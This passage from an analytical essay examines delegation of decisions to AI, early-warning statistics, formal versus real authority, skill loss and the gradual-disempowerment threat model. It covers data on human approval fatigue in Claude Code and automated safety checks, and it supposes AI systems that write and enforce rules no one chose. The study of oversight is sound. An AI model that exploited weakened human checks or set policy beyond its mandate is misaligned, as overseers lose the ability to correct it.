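Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices changed over these months, so part of the rise may come from what they learned about which tasks agents do well. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

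Measures of activity rise faster than measures of progress. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. OpenAI warns that the pace of research will probably not rise as fast as such figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks and experiments still need computing power.

Anthropic has published the figure that comes closest to a substitution curve. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. On an S-curve, this rise would require a *b* of at least 7 per year, more than twenty times the value for cars replacing horses. The comparison is rough, since Claude produced some of the ratings and AI companies are among the keenest adopters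 of AI. Still, the figure shows that delegation can grow much faster in one organisation than the national surveys suggest.

Releases have also come closer together. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. The interval measures how often users face a change, not how large the change is, since a company could divide the same progress among more releases. But a shorter interval leaves users less time to recover from each change. In the running example, a disturbance fades almost completely within sixty days when λ is 0.10 per day. When λ is 0.02, 30% of it remains after sixty days, so the next model arrives before people have finished adjusting to the last one.

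### When the forcing is too fast for a warning

Early-warning statistics need forcing that changes slowly relative to the system's recovery. *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems* (Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic sliding-window method before adapting it to seasonal systems. In the basic method, the forcing should barely change within a window, and each window should cover many recovery times.

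Suppose that λ falls in a straight line from 0.10 to 0.02 per day, as in the first section's example, and that an observer takes daily readings and uses a two-year window, as in the study of electric-car adverts. Before the approach begins, the variance is 5 and the autocorrelation 0.90. The speed of the fall is the only thing that changes:

| | λ falls over five years | λ falls over six months |
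|---|---|---|
| Length of the approach, in recovery times of 50 days | about 36 | fewer than 4 |
| Variance on the last day (25 if the system could settle) | 24 | 19 |
| Variance in the last two-year window | about 15 | 6 |
| Autocorrelation in the last two-year window | 0.97 | 0.92 |

In the five-year case, the variance in the window almost triples, which gives the observer good reason to worry. In the six-month case, the variance rises by only 20%, when chance alone would typically move it by about 17%, and the rise in autocorrelation is no more convincing. The signal is weak partly because three quarters of the last window comes from before the approach began, and partly because the fluctuations haven't had time to grow to the size that weaker recovery would eventually allow.

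Shortening the window to the last three months excludes more of the earlier calm but makes the variance estimate unreliable. Three months cover so few recovery times that the sampling error is about three quarters of the variance itself.

Observing more systems can partly make up for observing them for less time. If 1,000 firms approached the threshold together and their shocks were independent, an analyst could estimate autocorrelation separately for each firm over three months and average the estimates. This would cut the sampling error by a factor of about 32. AI suppliers may have records from that many similar customers, while a researcher studying a single lake has only one record. The method would fail if the firms were at very different stages, and shared updates would make their records less independent.

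Faster forcing also carries a system further past a threshold before anything visible happens. Suerhoff and colleagues use a standard result for a fold, in which the delay between crossing the threshold and the jump is proportional to the crossing speed raised to the power −1/3. If the forcing moves ten times as fast, the delay shrinks only by a factor of 2.2, so the forcing travels 4.6 times as far past the threshold before the jump. These numbers are a rough guide, since the formula holds strictly only for slow crossings. They suggest that if AI capability is the forcing, as some models assume, rapid improvement could leave it well past the critical level by the time anybody noticed.

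### Tipping because of speed alone

A system can also tip without crossing any critical level. In *Tipping points in open systems* (2012), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues distinguished rate-induced tipping from tipping caused by the loss of a stable state or by random shocks. In rate-induced tipping, a stable state exists at every level of the external forcing, but it moves too fast for the system to follow. A ball in a bowl stays inside if someone slides the bowl slowly across a table. If they jerk the bowl away, the ball goes over the rim, even though the bowl is just as deep.

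A made-up example shows how this could happen at the building firm. Let *g* be the number of functions in its AI system that the staff have not yet learned to check. New functions arrive at a rate *r* per month, and

dg/dt = r − 0.10g(1 − g/40)

The last term is the rate at which staff catch up. They deal with a small backlog steadily, but as it grows, unnoticed mistakes take up the time they need for learning. Above forty functions, the backlog grows even if nothing new arrives. Staff catch up fastest when the backlog is twenty functions, at a rate of one per month.

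Suppose sixty new functions arrive over eighty months, or 0.75 a month. The backlog settles at ten and disappears after the last function arrives. If the same sixty arrive over twenty months, or three a month, the backlog reaches 49 and keeps growing after they stop arriving. The AI system ends up equally capable in both cases, so a search for a dangerous level of capability would find nothing.

Whether a warning precedes this kind of tipping depends on how the pace changes. When the backlog settles at ten, the firm recovers from a small disturbance half as fast as it would with no backlog. If *r* rose gradually towards one, recovery would slow further, and early-warning statistics such as autocorrelation could detect it. A sudden doubling from 0.75 to 1.5, about the size of the acceleration METR estimates at Anthropic, would skip that gradual slowing. The backlog would still take almost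 four years to grow from ten to forty. During those years, its size would be a better indicator than autocorrelation, provided that someone was tracking it.

### Slow institutions

New models affect a firm or a court through what people let them do, and Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set that pace. Suppose that capability makes a large jump within six months, but institutions close the remaining gap between what AI can do and what they let it do at a rate of one third per year. The effective forcing then takes a little over three years to make 63% of its total change. That is about 24 times a recovery time of fifty days, which might be long enough for a warning.

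The reply is strongest for decisions that require a contract, a change in the law or a new computer system. It is weaker for tasks that people have already handed over, because upgrades reach these without a new decision. It also assumes that institutions adjust gradually, but a firm that reviews its invoice process every four years may ignore several generations of AI and then take in all the improvement at once.

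But an institution that is slow to adopt AI may also be slow to recover. If an office takes two years to recover from a disturbance because it must rehire staff and rewrite its procedures, forcing spread over five years lasts only two and a half recovery times. That makes a warning less likely than in the six-month case in the table. Slow adoption therefore improves the chance of a warning only where people can still correct a small mistake much faster than they adopt the next system.

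## Handing over decisions as well as production

The building firm knowingly handed over a decision when it let its AI system approve small payments without asking anyone. People can also hand over a decision without noticing, by continuing to sign for choices they no longer examine. Buying an electric car involves no similar handover, because the buyer still decides where to drive it.

### Formal and real authority

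Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board and often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate several possible projects. The boss has the right to choose, and with probability *E* she learns which project suits her best. If she does, she picks it whatever the subordinate recommends. If she doesn't, she accepts his recommendation, because a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him at any time. Rubber-stamping can therefore be sensible when the boss doesn't know enough, and it becomes more common when she has too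 many activities to oversee or must decide quickly.

Now suppose that a council official decides applications for housing benefit, and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. Let α be the probability that the system recommends what she would have chosen after reading the file. She overrules it only if she has read the file and disagrees, so

approval rate = 1 − E(1 − α)

Two officials who each receive 200 recommendations a month can have the same approval rate for very different reasons:

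| | Official who reads every file | Official who reads one file in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 200 | 20 |
| Recommendations that are wrong by her own standards | 6 | 60 |
| Recommendations she rejects | 6 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations she approves | 0 | 54 |

Both officials have formal authority over all 200 decisions. The one who reads every file also has real authority over all 200, and approves 97% because the advice is good. The other has real authority over only twenty. A high approval rate therefore does not prove that someone has lost control.

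Counting users or tasks doesn't help either, because both officials use AI for the same task. If the careful official slowly became as careless as the other, a survey of AI use would record no change.

The theory doesn't fit AI perfectly. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has aims of his own, such as a better career. The arithmetic also works for an AI system with no aims, since ordinary mistakes lower α too. Aghion and Tirole also argue that a boss can gain by giving up formal authority, because a subordinate who can't be overruled has more reason to look for good projects. An official who delegates to software gains time, but delegating presumably doesn't make the software search more thoroughly.

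### What people approve

The most direct way to estimate *E* is to plant some clearly wrong recommendations and count how many the person catches. Anthropic did this for its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

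According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user might approve just as many. For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

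An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. In this experiment, giving a person the final say on commands the check allowed would have raised the total blocked to 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers, working in a test environment, may also have been less careful than people with their own files at risk. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is much better evidence of inattention than an approval rate of 97%.

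Users seem to pay more attention to larger choices. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, but the figure suggests that many people who approve commands with little scrutiny still want to decide what the agent should do.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the increase in interruptions follows from the drop in manual approval, because a person who approves every action has little need to interrupt.

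The same study has thinner evidence on agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in about 73% of these agents' actions, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, so people were less often involved in the tasks with the most to check. Claude made these estimates, and "involved" could describe either of the two officials.

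No boss reviews the decisions people make outside work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found that some users treated the assistant as an authority. Assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. The potential for this kind of disempowerment rose over time in conversations that users had given feedback on. The study could not establish why, and the trend might come from a change in who gives feedback.

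Evidence about governments comes mostly from single cases. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. The title is weak evidence of real authority. Judging that authority would require knowing how often officials change the system's recommendations on bids, and whether they read the bids first.

### How institutions could stop needing people

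If a benefits official stops reading files, her superiors may notice the bad decisions. If they don't, applicants can appeal, and voters can punish the government. One person's loss of real authority therefore falls far short of humanity's loss of control. In their gradual disempowerment argument, Kulveit and colleagues try to explain why all these corrections might weaken together. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and thinking, and that institutions have less reason to serve people as competition pushes them to replace people with AI.

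The early stages would feel like success. A financial firm's AI system trades better than its rivals' human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI system's advice, and the share price collapses because the system had the better strategy.

The official loses real authority because she doesn't read the files, and she could regain it by reading them. The board, however, may know exactly what it wants but be unable to choose it, because that would mean giving up an advantage its competitors keep. More information would not help unless the competitors gave it up too.

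Economic, political and cultural effects could then reinforce one another. Rich companies can buy political influence, and media companies that use AI to hold people's attention may learn to change what people want, including from politicians. Voters would still approve their governments, but their approval would be less of an independent check.

There is some historical support for the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments are often less accountable. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it discovered the oil.

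Pensioners are a harder case for the argument because most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful groups of voters. A defender could reply that pensioners' votes count because people carry out the result: officials pay the pensions, judges enforce the law, and soldiers obey whoever won. If AI did all of that work, the vote would depend on institutions that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. So the disagreement is largely about whether laws and elections would keep their force without people to carry them out, which no country has tested.

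### What this changes in a model of substitution

Physical technologies have some influence over the forces that oppose them, through the people who make and use them. Makers and drivers of electric cars help to set transport policy, for example, while businesses that depend on petrol lobby in the other direction. AI could have much more influence, because it can itself do the work of the auditors, officials and journalists who find mistakes and press for correction.

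The original numerical example shows what might follow. Let *y* be the distance between the share of payments that break the building firm's rules and its usual level. People correct such deviations at a rate of 0.10 per day. Now suppose that an AI system takes over 80% of the correcting, and that it either corrects nothing or works twice as fast as people did:

| | People do all the correcting | AI takes over 80% and corrects nothing | AI takes over 80% and works twice as fast |
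|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate λ | 0.10 per day | 0.02 per day | 0.18 per day |
| Recovery time | 10 days | 50 days | 5.6 days |
| Variance | 5 | 25 | 2.8 |
| Autocorrelation, daily data | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Share of correction done by people | 100% | 100% | 11% |

If the AI system corrects nothing, the numbers are the same as in the original example. So handing decisions to AI does not by itself stop early-warning statistics from working.

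If the AI system works twice as fast, every indicator improves, even though people now do only a ninth of the correcting. The recovery rate does not indicate who chose the level to which the system returns. This may be a plain success for the firm. A common objection to the disempowerment argument is that advanced AI will help people deal with such problems, and here it does, as long as the firm still writes the rules. But if AI systems also wrote the rules, they could enforce a policy that no one had chosen, and the statistics would look just as healthy.

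Corrective feedback might also grow stronger as delegation spreads. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it has already done. He draws on Roland's point in *War and Technology* that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and fear of losing control to AI could similarly mobilise people before they have lost much. In the model, λ would then rise at first. Kulveit and colleagues' argument holds only if this reaction comes too late, or from people who no longer have the power to act on it.

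Delegation may also change the measurements. Suppose the benefits office records an error only when an official spots one. If she goes from reading every file to reading one in ten, recorded errors fall by about 90% and fluctuate less, so the record looks more stable even though control has weakened. When an AI system classifies the records, a change in the system can also change the results. If a new version of Claude judged human involvement more generously, Anthropic's figure of 73% would rise without any change in what people did.

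### Loans, aircraft and share trading

Machines have made or shaped important decisions for decades. American lenders began to use credit scores in the 1950s. A loan officer who always follows the score has little real authority over who gets a loan. But people outside the bank can still correct some mistakes, because American law since the 1970s has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit and has allowed borrowers to dispute errors in their files.

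Boeing's 737 MAX is a more troubling precedent. Its flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, so it depended for information on the company it was supposed to correct. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this same mechanism, although AI was not involved here. Boeing was still corrected, because crash investigators and foreign regulators depended less on the company. Governments around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

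In share trading, software acts too fast for a person to approve each trade. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the crash, in which automated trading may have played a part, led to new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Traders had given up control over individual trades, but regulators kept control over when trading must stop by setting the price limits that trigger a halt.

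Governments have been slower to correct automated decisions that hurt people with little power. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and sent hundreds of thousands of people demands for money that many did not owe. The government abandoned the method in late 2019, after legal challenges. The people harmed by the errors did not have the power to stop them. Complexity cannot explain the three-year delay, because a clerk could have checked the calculation by hand.

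Handing decisions to machines is therefore not new, and neither is a corrector that relies on what it is supposed to correct. AI could differ by reaching more correctors at once. A general AI system can draft a banking law, advise the regulator and write a newspaper article about the result, none of which a credit score can do. It is not known whether the people who do such work have handed over any real authority, because nobody has measured their equivalent of *E*.

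### Whether people will keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as many factory workers now supervise machines. They do not expect this control to depend on a person approving every action. In 2025 they wrote that a system requiring such approval usually either turns the person into a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor that doesn't require it. Anthropic's finding that people miss most dangerous commands fits this view.

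They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic stops and strict limits on what an AI system can access. The benefits office example shows why these might work. The official who reads twenty of her 200 files finds six wrong recommendations. If she chose the files at random, she can estimate that about 30% of all recommendations are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%. Even a 12% error rate would be a good reason to suspend the system. If she has the power to act on what she found, she can regain control of the system even though she has lost control of most individual cases.

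Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the industry. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

The evidence from self-driving cars is good, but it leaves two gaps. First, markets punish errors that cost the company money, but a benefits system that wrongly refuses poor applicants may save its owner money, as Robodebt was meant to do. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about systems that serve their owners well. Second, Cruise lost its licence because a regulator could take it away, so its case does not show what would happen if regulators themselves came to depend on AI.

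An audit can also fail because the council has no alternative to the system. If the staff who used to process applications by hand have been dismissed or have lost the skill, an official who finds that 30% of the recommendations are wrong may have to keep using it. She would have the information that the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model lacks, but she still wouldn't have real authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends partly on their claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. That is less comforting if the person contributes almost nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment, although spotting a dangerous command is only one narrow task. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis and do not claim to know what follows the period they describe.

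Kapoor and colleagues, who want to reform institutions, now regard resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. This moves them somewhat closer to Kulveit and colleagues, who also want to strengthen human control before it weakens. On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that people can hand over individual decisions and still direct a system. But their best examples all depend on someone outside the system who can see a failure and has the power to stop it.

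### Which records could carry a warning

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of human influence, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the complexity of legislation and AI's role in legal processes. Most would produce data too slowly for early-warning statistics. A parliament, for example, passes too few laws in a year. Unsupervised spending is more promising, because banks could in principle record it every day if they could tell which payments an AI system had made on its own.

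At present, the records that come closest are the logs of AI suppliers. They are frequent enough, but what the suppliers publish is not consistent enough:

| Measure | What is public | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Claude Code's requests | Two figures, 93% and 97% | Anthropic changed the approval system |
| Length of Claude Code's longest turns | Seven-day averages over about four months | Smoothing and a changing user base |
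| Human involvement in customers' agents | One estimate, 73% | No repeated readings |
| Disempowerment potential in conversations | A trend in user feedback | Users choose what to rate |

The 93% figure comes from Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, which cites Anthropic's own data. Between the two figures, rejections fell from 7% to 3% of requests. That may mean that users became less careful, but the product also changed, and the approval rate doesn't count commands that run without a request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the automated check in March. It became available to everyone in July, and in August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. By June, half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without a request, and this share was growing by about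 five percentage points every five weeks.

Changes in who uses a product can be just as misleading. Suppose half of the users are experienced and let the agent run freely in 40% of sessions, while the other half are new and do so in 20%, giving an average of 30%. If the number of users doubles and all the newcomers behave like the new users, the average drops to 25% although nobody has changed their habits. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic gives this as one possible reason why the product's longest turns became shorter.

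A less obvious problem is that smoothing itself raises autocorrelation. Averaging purely random daily figures over seven days gives them a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.86, because neighbouring averages share six of their seven days. In the original example, the rise in autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.98 would become a rise from 0.987 to 0.997 after the same averaging. That leaves the statistic almost no room to increase, so researchers would need the unsmoothed figures.

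They would also need to follow the same people over time. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The sample is large but averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it cannot show how quickly someone's habits recover after a disturbance.

Nobody appears to have published early-warning statistics for any measure of who decides. The best candidate would be a new data series, collected by suppliers or employers who regularly planted harmless but clearly wrong AI recommendations and recorded what share of them people caught. With a thousand tests a day, they could measure a catch rate of 13.6% to within about two percentage points. The tests might also help people stay alert, like the "fire drills" that Park and colleagues recommend for maintaining skills.

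Busy periods at the benefits office would provide the disturbances. During a backlog, officials read fewer files and the catch rate falls. The rate should return to normal once the backlog clears. If it took longer to recover after each successive busy period, as interest in electric cars took longer to fade after each burst, that would be a sign that people's control over their decisions was weakening.

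## Whether delegation can be undone

A benefits office could switch off its AI system in an afternoon, but applications would keep arriving, and the staff who used to decide them may have left or lost the skill.

A return from electric cars to petrol ones would meet a different obstacle, the lack of petrol cars. Almost anyone who drives an electric car could drive a petrol one tomorrow, but manufacturers would have converted their engine plants, and the companies that supplied exhausts and fuel injectors would have closed or found other work. Some know-how would also be lost, since engineers retire and drawings never record everything. With delegation to AI, most of the loss would be know-how.

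### The price of going back

Hysteresis, in which a change outlasts its cause, can arise from ordinary costs. In an earlier example, a building firm switched from having a clerk check invoices at $1.50 each to using an AI system at $1. Suppose the clerk has since left and the AI supplier raises its price. To go back, the firm must spend $10,800 on recruiting and training someone and rewriting its procedure. Spread over three years at 12,000 invoices a year, that adds 30 cents per invoice, so the firm returns to hand-checking only if the AI system costs more than $1.80 per invoice.

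At a price of $1.60, this firm keeps its AI system, while an otherwise identical firm that had never delegated would keep its clerk.

How easily a company can undo delegation depends on what other companies have done. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service, began recruiting human agents again in 2025. It could do so because many people still knew how to do the job. If every company had delegated customer service for twenty years, each would find it much harder to go back, even if any one of them could have done so easily at the start.

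Institutions can deliberately keep a skill alive. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars after GPS made it seem unnecessary, then resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS. Sextants, textbooks and people who could teach it still existed.

### Evidence that skills fade

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations that find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of a doctor's skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this share at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Once introduced,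 the system was on for some days and off for others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop, but a change in patients might. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between patients may remain.

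Another reason for this doubt is that, in the same study, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived. Either they had become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The drop was also largest at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, perhaps partly because unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

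Even if the fall in skill is real, these doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens once the AI has gone. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases. The study recorded how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

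| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. Neither group showed a lasting loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade after people stop using AI, which would be the opposite of hysteresis.

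The true effect could be smaller than their study's estimate. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final detection rate between about 23% and 31%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

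The evidence of harm is stronger for students, but it concerns learning rather than forgetting. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on an exam they took without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

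Students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less than classmates who had practised without AI, but this does not show that they lost a skill they already had. Learning less is easy to repair while there are teachers who know the subject. It would be much harder to repair if the next generation of teachers had also learned with such a chatbot.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed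 instrument.

Nobody tested these sixteen pilots before they began to use automation, so the study cannot show how much skill they lost, or how fast. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures got worse. Checking invoices and deciding benefit claims depend on mental skills like those that declined.

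None of these studies gives a recovery rate. To measure one, researchers would have to take AI away from people whose unaided performance had fallen, then test them repeatedly as they practised. Pedersen and colleagues came closest, but they found no clear loss in performance and reported only a single average for the months after the AI was removed.

### Withdrawing a model

Governments can take an AI system out of use and restore it faster than they could a popular car. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned nineteen days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

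But the order removed two models, and many other AI systems remained available. A customer could move its work to another model, postpone it until July or give it back to people, and only the last of these undoes delegation. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors appear to have published usage figures for those weeks. Even if they had, a fall in the use of one company's models would not show where the work had gone, though the customers' own records would.

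Other models may be much harder to remove. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese AI models. Their examples of such companies include Airbnb and DoorDash. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs believe removing the models later would take years.

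A company can delete an AI model in minutes, but replacing it can take years. A company that has adapted a model to its own data, written instructions to suit it and tested its products with it must repeat much of that work for a replacement. These models can also be downloaded, so there are many copies and no single supplier can switch them all off.

The chairs want to restrict Chinese models, and their estimate is a warning rather than a measurement. They also want American models to replace the Chinese ones, which would leave AI doing just as much work. Returning the work to people would mean paying to find and train them as well as to remove the software.

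### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues, whose idea of monitoring skills for slower recovery appeared in the first section, offer a mathematical account of how people might become unable to return. Let *H* be people's average skill and *D* the share of tasks they delegate, both between 0 and 1. If everyone behaves alike, the model is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

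In the first equation, α sets how fast people learn from the tasks they still do, and β sets how fast they forget how to do the ones they delegate. Learning builds on existing skill, so it is slow when skill is low. The term ε, which is 0.01, represents a remaining capacity to relearn through education or training.

In the second equation, *K* is again AI's capability, and γ sets how strongly people respond when *K* exceeds their own skill. The term with δ represents social pressure, which makes delegation grow faster as more people delegate.

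When skill is nearly complete and delegation is rare, *H* is close to 1 and *D*² is tiny. The second equation then reduces to

dD/dt ≈ −γ(1 − K)D

which gives the recovery rate mentioned in the first section, λ = γ(1 − *K*). This rate falls fivefold as *K* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If γ were 0.2 per day, λ would fall from 0.10 to 0.02 per day, the same as in the first section's example.

As recovery slows, a smaller push is enough to prevent it. In a fully skilled society, delegation grows from the start if δ*D* exceeds γ(1 − *K*). Park and colleagues set both γ and δ to 0.5 in their baseline, so this happens when *D* exceeds 1 − *K*:

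| AI capability *K* | Recovery rate | Recovery time | Delegation that grows from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | above 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 13 | above 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 | above 10% |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 100 | above 2% |

At *K* = 1, any delegation leads to complete dependence. In Park and colleagues' simulations, skill collapses at a lower *K*, about 0.85. Random fluctuations are one reason, as the first section explained, but the starting point probably matters too. The 100 simulated people begin with skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. In the two equations with baseline settings and no randomness, skill recovers fully from that starting point when *K* is 0.70 but collapses when *K* is 0.85. A society that began with more skill or less delegation could tolerate more capable AI.

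The equations also suggest monitoring how quickly people take tasks back after a burst of AI use, rather than monitoring their skill. Delegation recovers more slowly as AI improves, whereas skill lowered slightly by a year of cancelled training recovers at a rate of about α, whatever the value of *K*. In the baseline, α is 0.05, so delegation does not become the slower of the two to recover until *K* passes 0.90, by which point average skill in the simulations has already collapsed.

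### How long relearning would take

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. If each time unit is a month and the decay rate β is 0.03, fully skilled people who delegate everything for ten years fall to exp(−0.03 × 120), or about 3%, of full skill. If they then stop using AI, their skill returns to 50% in about five and a half years and to 90% in nine.

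Relearning starts slowly but speeds up as skill returns. The paper's supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 time units from no skill to 50%, apparently because it uses the starting pace throughout. Solving the equation gives about 92, much closer to the recovery time of 78 in the main text.

People in this model are trapped because they do not stop delegating. Once skill is gone, full delegation is stable at every value of *K*, including zero. People would keep giving tasks to an AI system that could do none of them, because everyone else did. This degree of hysteresis is implausible, since a firm whose AI system stopped working would have to stop using it, however badly prepared its staff were.

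Recovery in the model therefore requires an outside force, such as an outage or a rule that people do part of the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulate both with *K* at 0.9. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill is 0.35, compared with 0.13 when it never fails. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises average skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Even a 40% requirement raises it to only 0.53.

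### The evidence behind the threshold

To estimate *K*, Park and colleagues divide AI's scores on four tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-4 scores 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold of 0.85, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.96 in April 2025. Passing a law exam is much easier than running a law firm, and Park and colleagues accept that their values are upper bounds. The measure is also capped at 1, so it cannot capture much of the progress since then. The simulations give no timescale in years for a collapse, so the absence of one since 2023 does not refute the model, but the lack of a timescale also makes the threshold hard to test.

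The estimates of forgetting are also weak. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues calculate β from one figure for decline over one period, and a curve with one adjustable number can always match one observation. Two of the four figures do not measure a decline. One shows that Turkish students learned less than their classmates. The other comes from a companion to the simulator study, in which 38% of pilots failed a task. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the task.

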